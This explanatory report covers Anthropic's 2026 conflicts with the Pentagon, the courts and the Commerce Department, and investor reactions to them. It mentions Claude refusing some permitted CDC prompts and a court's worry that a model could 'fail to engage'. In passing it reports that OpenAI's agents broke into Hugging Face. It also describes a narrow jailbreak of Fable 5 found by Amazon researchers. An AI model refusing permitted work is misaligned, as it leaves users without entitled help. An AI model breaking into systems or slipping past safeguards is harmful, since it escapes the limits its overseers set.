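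OpenAI announced an agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon just as Anthropic was losing its business there. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer". Amodei told his staff the same day that this was "safety theater".

### Two designations and two lawsuits

On 3 March Hegseth issued two formal designations under different statutes, and Anthropic received notice of both the next day. The statutes are similar, but the differences in their wording later decided the cases.

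Congress passed Section 3252 in 2010 to protect military computer systems from tampering. It covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce unwanted functions into it, or otherwise subvert it. Section 4713 comes from a 2018 law on the federal supply chain. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this section covers such acts by "any person" and also covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation. Under the Section 4713 designation, the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days and told contractors not to use them in defense work.

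The government's reasoning is in a four-page memo that Michael signed on 2 March, one working day after Hegseth's announcement. Michael wrote that the risk rose in steps:

- Anthropic insisted on terms that would restrict the department more than the law does.
- It asked for what he described as an approval role in operational decisions. He later explained that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to its limits if the department called it in real time.
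- It began to use the negotiations for public relations, "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".
- During active operations, Anthropic's leadership questioned how the military was using Claude.

He feared that the company would disable or alter the model in the middle of a mission.

Anthropic sued on 9 March. It challenged the Section 3252 designation, along with Trump's order and Hegseth's announcement, before Lin in San Francisco. It challenged the Section 4713 designation in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

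On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction suspending the measures before her until she could decide the case. Her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California) describes a public debate in which Anthropic considered Claude unready for two uses and the department insisted that the decision was its own to make. Fortune (2026) quotes her view that the department could have stopped using Claude if it was worried about its chain of command, and that the measures "appear designed to punish Anthropic". She did not require the Pentagon to buy anything from the company, and she delayed the order for a week so that the government could appeal. The government appealed but never asked for an emergency stay, and both sides later agreed to put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

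On 8 April a three-judge panel in Washington refused to suspend the other designation but agreed to hear the case quickly. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the department obtains vital AI technology during an active military conflict. In the passage that The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reprints, they already traced the designation to a refusal by Anthropic. For the next four months other agencies could use Claude again, while the Pentagon could exclude it.

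### The California ruling of 27 August

To win a First Amendment retaliation claim, a plaintiff must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government did something that would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for that action. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

Lin ruled that Anthropic had shown all three. The protected speech was its public argument about limits on military and surveillance uses of AI. The government did not contest the deterrent effect, and Lin relied mainly on officials' own words to establish motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of arrogance and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael's memo cited the company's decision to "publicly spat" with the department as a reason to distrust it. She also thought it significant that the government announced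 the punishment on social media the day after Amodei's statement, before anyone had begun the formal process of finding a security risk. She concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, presumably for other AI companies and defense contractors to see.

The government replied that if Anthropic had refused the clause without any public statement, the department "would have assessed the same risk". Lin rejected this for several reasons. The two restrictions had been in place for two years while the government praised the company and raised its clearances. Nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk before the dispute reached the press. And on 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote "I think we are very close here", which he was unlikely to write to a company he believed might sabotage military software.

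Another of Lin's reasons is weaker. By the summer the government was claiming that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract said, and she took this as a concession that the company could not have escaped the designation by giving in. But a customer who loses trust in a supplier over a refusal may not regain it when the supplier backs down. There is better evidence from the meeting of 24 February, where Hegseth presented the designation as something Anthropic would avoid by signing. He was using the threat to win a negotiation, which is hard to reconcile with a settled belief that the company was dangerous.

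The department's security argument also changed during the lawsuit. In a declaration on 17 March, Michael said that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. Anthropic answered that it cannot access a model once the military has installed it, and that the department tests each new version before approving it. Michael's next declaration, a week later, addressed only the risk that a future update might contain something harmful. Lin also noted that the government had since been discussing with Anthropic the use of Mythos, a newer model, for sensitive work, and she doubted that officials who truly feared sabotage would do so.

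Her other findings went mostly Anthropic's way:

- **The statute.** Section 3252 is about covert acts by an adversary, and Anthropic had openly argued over contract terms.
- **Procedure.** Hegseth never explained to Congress what milder measures he had considered. The regulations required a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it, and he was also the official negotiating with Anthropic.
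- **Due process.** Anthropic had no chance to answer the accusations before the government labelled it a danger.
- **The secondary boycott.** The government conceded that no statute authorised it.

She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also ruled for several agencies that had done nothing to carry out the ban or, on one claim, had taken only interim steps.

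### The Washington decision of 25 September

Lin's ruling did not affect the Section 4713 designation, because that statute was not before her. A month later the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one. Republican presidents had nominated all three judges, and Trump had nominated the two in the majority.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for its finding. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that he cited restrictions Anthropic had trained into Claude, which had stopped it from doing things government users asked for, and a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude from an overseas military operation. In his view, because Anthropic could enforce its contract terms through training, the department could reasonably worry that a defense system would "fail to engage" when needed.

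Lin had considered what appear to be the same two episodes and given them little weight. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used a commercial version of Claude that refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the episode involving the overseas operation, an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor a question, and Amodei later assured the department that the company had no objection. The courts saw the risk differently partly because they were applying different statutes. Section 3252 required the government to point to an adversary who might commit sabotage. The majority read Section 4713 to mean that a supplier that builds in a refusal is "manipulating" its product, even without bad intent. The law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", the judges wrote in a passage quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal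 Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They had no reason to doubt that the company acted with "noble intentions", and they had "no quarrel" with the conclusions of the California case.

The two decisions do conflict, however, on the Pentagon's motive. The majority rejected the retaliation claim because, in its view, the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for its advocacy on AI policy. In March, Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) had already called the company's stance principled, even noble, but observed that "the refusal itself is not speech". The post allowed for a possible exception because a language model is partly made of expression, so forcing a company to rebuild one might count as compelling it to speak. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank,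 joined a brief in California that similarly argued that Anthropic's design choices for Claude are protected expression.

The majority's distinction works for a supplier who refuses and keeps quiet, but it is harder to apply when the official who justified the exclusion complains in writing about what the supplier told the press, as Michael did. However, the appeals court was judging only the exclusion from defense work, which any customer might want after a failed negotiation. Lin also had to account for a government-wide ban on use and a boycott of private business, neither of which follows from a disagreement with the Pentagon over a contract clause.

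Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She wrote that under the decision a contractor must "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". She also wrote that Congress had in mind sabotage by foreign adversaries, not an American company openly building safety limits into its products.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the panel or the full court. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company argues that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that reaches every government contractor, and that the ruling conflicts with the court's own precedents on due process. One of those precedents is probably an 18 August decision, on which Lin had relied, in a case brought by the Chinese sensor maker Hesai. In that decision, the D.C. Circuit held that the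 government must give a company notice and a chance to respond before labelling it a security risk, unless there is a specific need for urgency. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed Anthropic's case as still open in mid-November.

The California injunction has become permanent. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reported no further action in that case as of the autumn.

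| Measure | Effect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order of 27 February | All federal agencies must stop using Anthropic's technology | Unlawful; agencies may not carry it out |
| Hegseth's announcement of 27 February | Military contractors may not do any business with Anthropic | Unlawful; the government conceded it had no statutory basis |
| Section 3252 designation | Excludes Anthropic from national security systems | Set aside in California |
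| Section 4713 designation | Removes Claude from Pentagon systems and from contractors' defense work | In force; rehearing requested |

A defense contractor can use Claude in work for civilian customers but not for the Pentagon, and civilian agencies may buy it. An agency can also drop Claude for ordinary reasons, since Lin's orders forbid only the unlawful measures.

### Whether support for AI laws played a part

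Neither court found that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for supporting AI regulation. Judge Lin protected the company's speech in favor of limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. She remarked that this speech fit the company's long record of public speech on AI safety, but she did not find that the earlier advocacy, or support for any bill, had motivated the government. She mentioned support for AI regulation only once, when describing a memo by Amodei. She left undecided Anthropic's theories of viewpoint discrimination and violation of the Petition Clause. That clause protects appeals to the government, including lobbying, but she did not describe the conduct on which the theory rested. The D.C. Circuit's majority expressly denied that advocacy on AI policy was the reason for the blacklisting.

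The government's lawyers defended the blacklisting by pointing out that Anthropic and Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years, and that officials acted only after the refusal. The argument is self-serving, but the dates support it, since the July award came after Anthropic had lobbied for state AI laws. According to the rehearing petition, the department did first insist on "all lawful uses" in September 2025, the month Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but this was probably a coincidence, since Hegseth soon imposed the same clause on every AI supplier.

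Amodei thought the department disfavoured Anthropic partly because of its support for regulation. He wrote a memo to staff on 27 February, the day of the ban, and the news site The Information published it on 4 March. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he told staff that the department disfavoured Anthropic because it had not supported Trump, supported "AI regulation", and had held to its red lines "with integrity". He also accused OpenAI and the department of telling "straight up lies".

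The memo is better evidence of what Amodei believed than of what officials intended. He had dealt with Michael for months and was writing to colleagues, not to a judge, so he probably meant it. But he was guessing at other people's motives within hours of a heavy loss, and a chief executive in that position has reason to tell his staff that they are suffering for their principles. The memo also did not help bring about the designation. Michael cited it in a court declaration on 17 March, but Lin saw no sign that officials knew of it when Hegseth signed the papers on 3 March. In its rehearing petition, Anthropic alleges retaliation for "speech about AI safety", without singling out regulation. That phrase could include arguing for new laws, but it also covers everything Amodei had said about weapons and surveillance.

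In their posts, Trump and Hegseth attacked Anthropic's supposed ideology, with phrases like "Radical Left", "effective altruism" and "Silicon Valley ideology", but did not mention state laws or SB 53. Sacks had used similar labels in October when he attacked the company's work on state laws. So by February, Anthropic's reputation as a political enemy came partly from its stand on regulation, and that reputation may have made officials more willing to use an extreme measure. This is the most plausible way the company's support for AI laws could have hurt it here, but no document that either court discussed confirms it.

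OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon should be a useful comparison, because OpenAI had not endorsed SB 53. If the Pentagon accepted real limits from OpenAI that it had refused to accept from Anthropic, the limits cannot have been the whole problem, and hostility to Anthropic in particular becomes a better explanation. If the "safety layer" was as empty as Amodei claimed, OpenAI agreed to the terms that Anthropic rejected, and the contract dispute explains most of the difference in how the two companies were treated. Even if the limits were real, the comparison would not show that Anthropic's support for regulation caused the hostility, because OpenAI was also on better terms with Trump in most other ways.

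Michael's email of 4 March is more informative. He was ready to sign with Anthropic that day if the two sides could agree on the wording, even though the company had not withdrawn its support for any AI law. Officials' views on SB 53 were therefore not preventing a deal.

The government's security argument, which doesn't involve regulation, explains part of the Pentagon's conduct. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argues that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. An officer who depends on software in combat has a good reason to want no conditions on its use. This would justify the Pentagon choosing another supplier, which Amodei had offered to help it do, but not removing Claude from the Treasury or the State Department.

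The contract dispute probably explains most of the Pentagon's decision to stop using Claude, and anger at Anthropic's public criticism probably explains much of the punishment that went beyond it. Anthropic's support for AI laws may have made the response harsher, but nobody has shown that it did, and the ban would probably have happened without SB 53.

In another sense the dispute was about regulation from the start. A clause permitting all lawful uses makes the law the only limit on what the military does with a model. Amodei objected that the law on surveillance had not caught up with AI, so Anthropic's two exceptions were substitutes for rules that Congress had not made. If Congress had banned AI-driven mass surveillance of Americans, Anthropic would not have needed an exception for it. The government answered that elected officials, not a company, should settle such questions. That is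 a serious argument, but it is easier to accept when legislators have considered the questions.

### Who filed briefs and who did not

The Washington case drew overwhelming support for Anthropic in amicus briefs, which outside groups file to tell a court how a case affects them. The docket published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists briefs from 149 former judges, former service secretaries, former national security officials, Catholic theologians, the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Cato Institute, among others. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI under Trump, joined one with the Foundation for American Innovation. The America First Policy Institute said it had filed the only brief supporting the government.

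Three trade associations that had opposed Anthropic's position on SB 53, Chamber of Progress, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, now supported the company. In California, associations of government contractors told Lin that the ban had frozen partnerships and left their members without clear guidance on products that already contained Anthropic's work. They feared that the government could do the same to any of them without findings or process. They could worry about that without agreeing with Anthropic about regulation, and their support suggests that much of the industry saw the case as being about the government's power over its suppliers.

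No frontier developer filed a brief in its own name in Washington, though employees of OpenAI and Google filed "in their personal capacities". In California, 38 people working at major AI companies warned Lin that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the risks of the technology. Their employers had reasons not to file themselves. OpenAI had just taken on work of the kind Anthropic was losing, and a company that sells to the Pentagon gains little by siding in court with a supplier the Pentagon has called a threat. A company can also object through an association's brief without using its own name. The developers' silence therefore doesn't show that they approved of the ban or were afraid of it.

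## Export controls, investigations and Trump's changing attitude, June to October 2026

On 12 June 2026, while the lawsuits over the Pentagon's blacklisting continued, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's two newest models so tightly that the company switched them off for every customer. The department lifted the restrictions 18 days later, after Anthropic changed the safeguards on one model and promised officials a larger role in future releases.

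### A voluntary framework and a compulsory order

Relations had been improving since April, when Anthropic released Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the company first gave it to only 12 American technology and financial firms, so that they could repair their own systems before hackers had similar tools. After consulting security agencies, it added some 40 American software companies to the programme, called Glasswing.

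Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced cyber capabilities. Under the framework, a developer could ask the government whether a model it was building met the threshold, let officials examine it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it, and choose those partners with the officials. Under section 3(c), nothing in this part of the order authorised mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

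Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, when the agencies still had more than seven weeks to finish this work. Both use the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners, while Fable 5 went on general sale with filters that block risky cybersecurity requests. According to a source close to Anthropic cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the company told the government about the release several times beforehand and the government did not object.

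Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that got Fable to do some security work its filters should have blocked. Amazon told Anthropic, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem on a call with White House officials, who referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies contacted the administration that evening and the next morning.

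Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It required the company to get a licence before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, and it warned of civil and criminal penalties. American export rules can treat sharing technology with a foreign national inside the country as an export, so the letter also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

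Lutnick acted at Trump's direction, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Amodei telephoned Lutnick that night after realising that the letter would in effect take the models offline, and Lutnick told him that this was the goal. The government had no licensing system to block the models, so it used the rule about foreigners to recall them.

### Why officials said they acted

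Officials said that Fable's safeguards had failed and that Anthropic had not taken the failure seriously. Sacks, who still advised Trump as co-chair of his council on science and technology, gave this account on X the next day. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* reports that he said Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" and claimed it had said Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. Sources in the same article said the government had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the June executive order.

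Anthropic's side disputes much of this. A source close to the company denied there was any retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. In the company's version, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take the models down, without explaining the threat. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the newest model.

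Both sides agree that the government asked for a withdrawal before it sent the letter, and that Anthropic had not agreed to one. They disagree over whether officials explained the danger and whether they would have accepted a fix instead. Anthropic says that Lutnick's letter contained no specifics about the security concern. If that is true, its complaint about the earlier call is more believable. But by the afternoon Amodei knew enough to argue that the jailbreak was minor, so he had some knowledge of the concern when he refused.

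Officials also had worries that predated Fable. Citing the Washington Post, Herrera and Nolan report that the administration had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later told it of about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic promptly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. Other reports identified the company as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. The National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connects the order to a suspicion that a Chinese organisation had accessed Mythos. If these reports are right, Amazon's warning brought forward a measure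 that some security officials already wanted for reasons unrelated to AI legislation.

Another explanation fits less well with the rest. An official said in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. If that was the reason, no repair by Anthropic could have been enough, yet officials spent the following weeks negotiating over repairs and lifted the order once they were satisfied.

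### Anthropic's reply and the suspicion of a pretext

Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed the reasons for it the same evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. It called the reported method narrow and objected to recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people over such a finding. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop frontier developers from releasing new models.

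Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that, in its own tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities that Fable had found for Amazon's researchers. In one case Fable had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same.

Anthropic had an interest in those results, but several outside specialists agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. Dozens of security executives signed an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief. They called the ability in question a normal feature of any model that can write secure code, according to *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*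 (Roytburg, 2026).

Officials answered that rival models did not reach the level of Mythos and so did not threaten national security. That reply concerns what Fable could do without safeguards, whereas the specialists were judging what the jailbreak had released. Still, a cautious official could reasonably worry that the next jailbreak might release more. Anthropic had said that models of this class were too dangerous for general release without safeguards, and an outside team found a gap in those safeguards in only two days. But the same reasoning would keep every such model off the market, because Anthropic says no developer can currently make a model immune to jailbreaks.

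The harshest interpretation of the order is that national security was an excuse to punish Anthropic, a possibility Combs (2026) raised three days later in *Is Trump using national security as excuse to punish Anthropic?* The main evidence is that a worldwide recall was out of proportion to a modest flaw, along with the administration's record. Trump had called the company "leftwing nut jobs" in a post (Fortune, 2026). On 14 June, Hegseth boasted that his department had thrown Anthropic out of its building "forever" and that every passing day proved the decision right. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who had sided with Anthropic in court, accused the government of acting "arbitrarily and abruptly". The legal basis was also doubtful. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan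 that Lutnick relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems, and that the order might not survive First Amendment scrutiny.

None of this shows that officials invented the concern. Hegseth was gloating over a measure that another department had imposed. The warning came from Amazon, which has billions of dollars invested in Anthropic, although it also sells competing models. Bessent, who took Jassy's call, had earlier helped the White House resume contact with Anthropic. Sacks, Anthropic's most persistent critic in the administration, wrote that weekend that the problem "should be easily resolved" and, in Fortune (2026), denied any link with the Pentagon dispute. An administration that wanted a lasting excuse to hurt the company would hardly have given it up in 18 days. Officials probably believed there was a danger, overestimated this flaw, and had little patience left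 for a company many of them disliked.

Anthropic's politics may have made the administration less patient. Herrera and Nolan trace the hostility mostly to the Pentagon contract, and mention Sacks's October 2025 attack over state regulation as an earlier stage of it. A technology policy expert in Washington told Fox Business that the administration will take a tough line when a company that leads the public conversation about AI safety seems reluctant to deal with a safety problem. On this view, Anthropic's advocacy made its resistance look hypocritical. A company that speaks loudly about danger could plausibly face this reaction even if it never endorsed a bill.

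In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent statutory process "grounded in technical facts". It objected that Lutnick's letter did not follow such a process. One person familiar with the matter called the result "a de-facto licensing regime". Ten days after an executive order disclaimed mandatory licensing, the administration was exercising a similar power over one company, without the published standards that a licensing law would normally contain.

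### Trump's change of tone

Amodei and Trump both attended the G7 summit in Évian, France, on 17 June. At a meeting with business leaders, Sam Altman of OpenAI sat beside Trump, and Amodei sat across the room next to the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Two days later Axios (2026) published an interview in which a reporter asked Trump whether he saw Anthropic or Amodei as a threat to national security. "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe," he said. He called Amodei "nice" and "smart" and said that he had responded quickly and responsibly. He also said that people "get put in prison immediately" over this kind of liability, and he did not rule out using the Defense Production Act, as Hegseth had threatened to do in February.

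Miami Herald's *White House reassesses perceived Anthropic danger* attributes the new tone to that summit, not to any change in the underlying dispute. The timing mostly supports this, since the export controls stayed in force for another 11 days. But Trump also cited the company's response, and by then Anthropic had sent senior technical staff to Washington and begun discussing a fix.

Those discussions decided the outcome. An official told Axios that Anthropic arrived intending to prove it had already solved the problem. The NSA and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged its changes inadequate and asked for more. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, went through the models' behaviour with government specialists. The company trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also interrupts harmless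 programming work more often. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, the old safeguards were better than officials had suggested on 12 June, even if the NSA wanted more.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and agencies. It withdrew the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In a letter quoted in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and the release of future models. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to powerful models, computing power for their research, and staff to work alongside government testers. Bove (2026),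 in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce and noted that the company, which was preparing to go public, had good reason to avoid another fight.

Anthropic gave up some control over how it releases models but did not change its position on regulation. In the announcement that listed its promises, it also asked for rules "codified in strong regulation" and applied equally to every frontier developer.

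At about the same time, OpenAI also delayed the full release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request and limited access to a small group of vetted partners, despite its better relations with Trump. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported the two restrictions together. Altman said he didn't like "the government picking the customers". Officials were evidently worried about powerful models in general, whatever the developer's politics.

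### Amodei's call for a slowdown and the FTC inquiry

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", arguing that developers should slow down. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to accepting outside evaluators without waiting for other companies. According to the news agency ANI, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match that commitment, while Elon Musk posted "Dario is right".

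*Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump attacked Amodei in a Truth Social post that month, calling him a "perfect little angel". By 14 September, Axios reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*, he had rejected guardrails on AI in favour of "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". At the end of the month he vowed never to "stifle" the industry, according to the Associated Press. Anthropic was still among the companies that signed his voluntary White House Accord on 29 September.

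Amodei's essay proposed steps that companies and governments could take together, and the head of his closest rival publicly agreed with him. The SB 53 endorsement, by contrast, backed a binding rule that the industry opposed. Trump was therefore reacting to advocacy for caution, and his response is little evidence of what happens to a company that disagrees with the rest of the industry over a law.

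Late in September, news also emerged that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection and competition regulator, was investigating AI developers. Anthropic's share registration document lists the inquiry among its disputes with Washington, but an FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that it covered the whole industry, including OpenAI and other laboratories. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reported that the inquiry had been going on for weeks, and had started before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the model-sharing company Hugging Face. OpenAI made that disclosure during the summer, so Amodei's essay cannot have prompted the inquiry. The FTC could still press one company harder than others within a broad investigation, but nothing public indicates that it has done so.

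### Regulation, compliance or something else

Anthropic's views on regulation did not change between June and October. When Lutnick sent his letter, the company wanted a law that would let the government block dangerous releases, and it still wanted one when he withdrew the letter. Over the same period it was threatened with criminal penalties, then praised by the president, then mocked. Its views on regulation may help explain a background level of hostility, but they cannot explain why its treatment changed so much.

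Whether a company complied explains the first two cases much better. Officials imposed controls after Anthropic declined to withdraw Fable, and removed them once it had made the changes they wanted. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 when asked and, as far as is known, never received an order like Lutnick's. Amodei was ridiculed in September despite cooperating, but Anthropic lost no product and, on the available evidence, no contract as a result. The same was true of Sacks's attack in October 2025.

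The comparison with OpenAI is imperfect because OpenAI's turn came second. It had just seen the government remove a competitor's best model from the market in a single evening, and a person familiar with the matter had already predicted to Axios that companies would not defy the White House again. It is also unclear whether a company that officials liked would have got more time to respond on 12 June. If past quarrels over state laws hurt Anthropic that day, they probably did so by making officials less willing to give it the benefit of the doubt.

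## Investors and customers: private pressure, revenue and the stock market listing

When Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude in February 2026, Anthropic had just raised $30 billion from investors at a valuation of $380 billion. Those investors stood to lose far more than the Pentagon contract was worth. They could press the company to settle, or they could refuse to fund it again. Anthropic had to take both possibilities seriously because it needs outside money to train its models.

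### What investors did in March

Some investors tried to limit the damage from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. *Anthropic investors push to de-escalate Pentagon clash over AI safeguards, sources say* (Seetharaman, Hu and Dastin, Reuters, 4 March) drew on seven people familiar with the matter. Amodei discussed the dispute with large investors and partners, including Andy Jassy of Amazon. The venture capital firms Lightspeed and Iconiq contacted Anthropic's executives, and some investors called people they knew in the administration. The investors mainly wanted to prevent a ban on Claude at every company that works for the Pentagon, which could have affected many of the businesses that brought in about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue.

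The investors told Anthropic they supported it but wanted a settlement. Some complained to Reuters that Amodei had antagonized Pentagon officials when he should have built good relationships with them, and one person briefed on the matter called it "an ego and diplomacy problem". Some also thought he could no longer give in, because he would lose employees and customers who admired his refusal. That limited how hard they could push him, since giving in might also hurt their investment.

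The same day, *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that Anthropic had come up at a recent meeting between Jassy and Hegseth. Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side, according to two people briefed on the meeting. Amazon had strong reasons to speak up, because it had invested billions in Anthropic, which was also the largest user of Amazon's own AI chips.

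Other investors kept quiet in public, but their silence is weaker evidence of lost support than Jassy's. One told Albergotti that speaking out might inflame the dispute while there was still hope of resolving it. Another said Anthropic had asked them to say nothing.

A large company could do more, as Microsoft (2026) did on 10 March when it filed a brief with the court in San Francisco supporting Anthropic's request for a temporary restraining order. Microsoft was a business partner of Anthropic and later bought shares in its private sale.

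Smaller investors disagreed. Mathews (2026), in *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, spoke to six investors in the company. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap said he "did not agree" with its position. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected its views on surveillance and autonomous weapons but regretted that the two sides were arguing in public, and he thought America's adversaries would accept far fewer limits. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected the dispute to be a "net positive" and said Amodei had done the right thing even if it turned out otherwise. These opinions probably had little effect on the company, because Anthropic had roughly 270 smaller investors and the largest ones, such as Amazon, mattered most.

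None of the investors in these three reports refused to invest, or withdrew, on political grounds. One of Mathews's six investors had recently sold a stake to another investor, but she gives no political reason for the sale. Others may have stayed away because of Anthropic's politics, since investors who pass on a private funding round rarely announce it, let alone explain why. But Anthropic had just raised $30 billion, so any who did stay away didn't leave it short of money.

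### Whether investors objected to Anthropic's support for regulation

The investors complained about Amodei's tone, the publicity and the two restrictions in the military contract. None of the investors quoted asked Anthropic to stop supporting AI laws. Albergotti mentioned state AI regulation, but as one of the subjects on which the company had clashed with the administration since May 2025.

There are two reasons not to read too much into that. The first is that people who bought shares in Anthropic generally knew what it stood for. One investor told Mathews about a 2023 dinner where Amodei became visibly distressed while talking about the dangers of AI and said that language models would never succeed unless people could trust them. Many early investors also had ties to effective altruism, which takes those dangers seriously. An investor who strongly disliked safety regulation would probably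 have put the money elsewhere. The second is that SB 53 cost Anthropic little, so even an investor focused entirely on profit had little reason to object.

Seetharaman and colleagues reported that some investors feared the dispute would scare off customers who wanted to avoid the administration's attention. The same worry could apply to regulation, because such customers don't care whether officials dislike Anthropic over a contract clause or a California law. If supporting regulation added to the hostility, it could cost the company sales even if no customer objected to the law itself.

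Amodei's memo of 27 February also blamed part of the hostility on the company's support for regulation. Newcomer's *Anthropic Apologizes for Calling It Like It Is* described him as right but his timing as terrible. On 5 March, the day after the memo leaked, Amodei apologized, mainly for its tone. The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court* reports that he said it did not reflect his "careful or considered views". The apology makes the memo somewhat weaker evidence that support for regulation contributed to the hostility.

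Investor pressure may have contributed to the apology, although a leaked memo insulting both the Pentagon and OpenAI gave Amodei reason enough to apologize. He didn't accept the Pentagon's clause, and Anthropic sued two working days later, on 9 March. If investors were pressing for a settlement, they got at most a more polite tone.

### How large the contract was

The Pentagon agreement was small beside the rest of Anthropic's business. It was worth up to $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year if the department spent the maximum. In February 2026 Anthropic's run-rate revenue was $14 billion:

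$100 million ÷ $14 billion ≈ 0.7 percent

If the department had spent all $200 million in one year, the share would have been about 1.4 percent. Both figures are upper limits, because an agreement worth "up to" a sum doesn't oblige the customer to spend the full amount.

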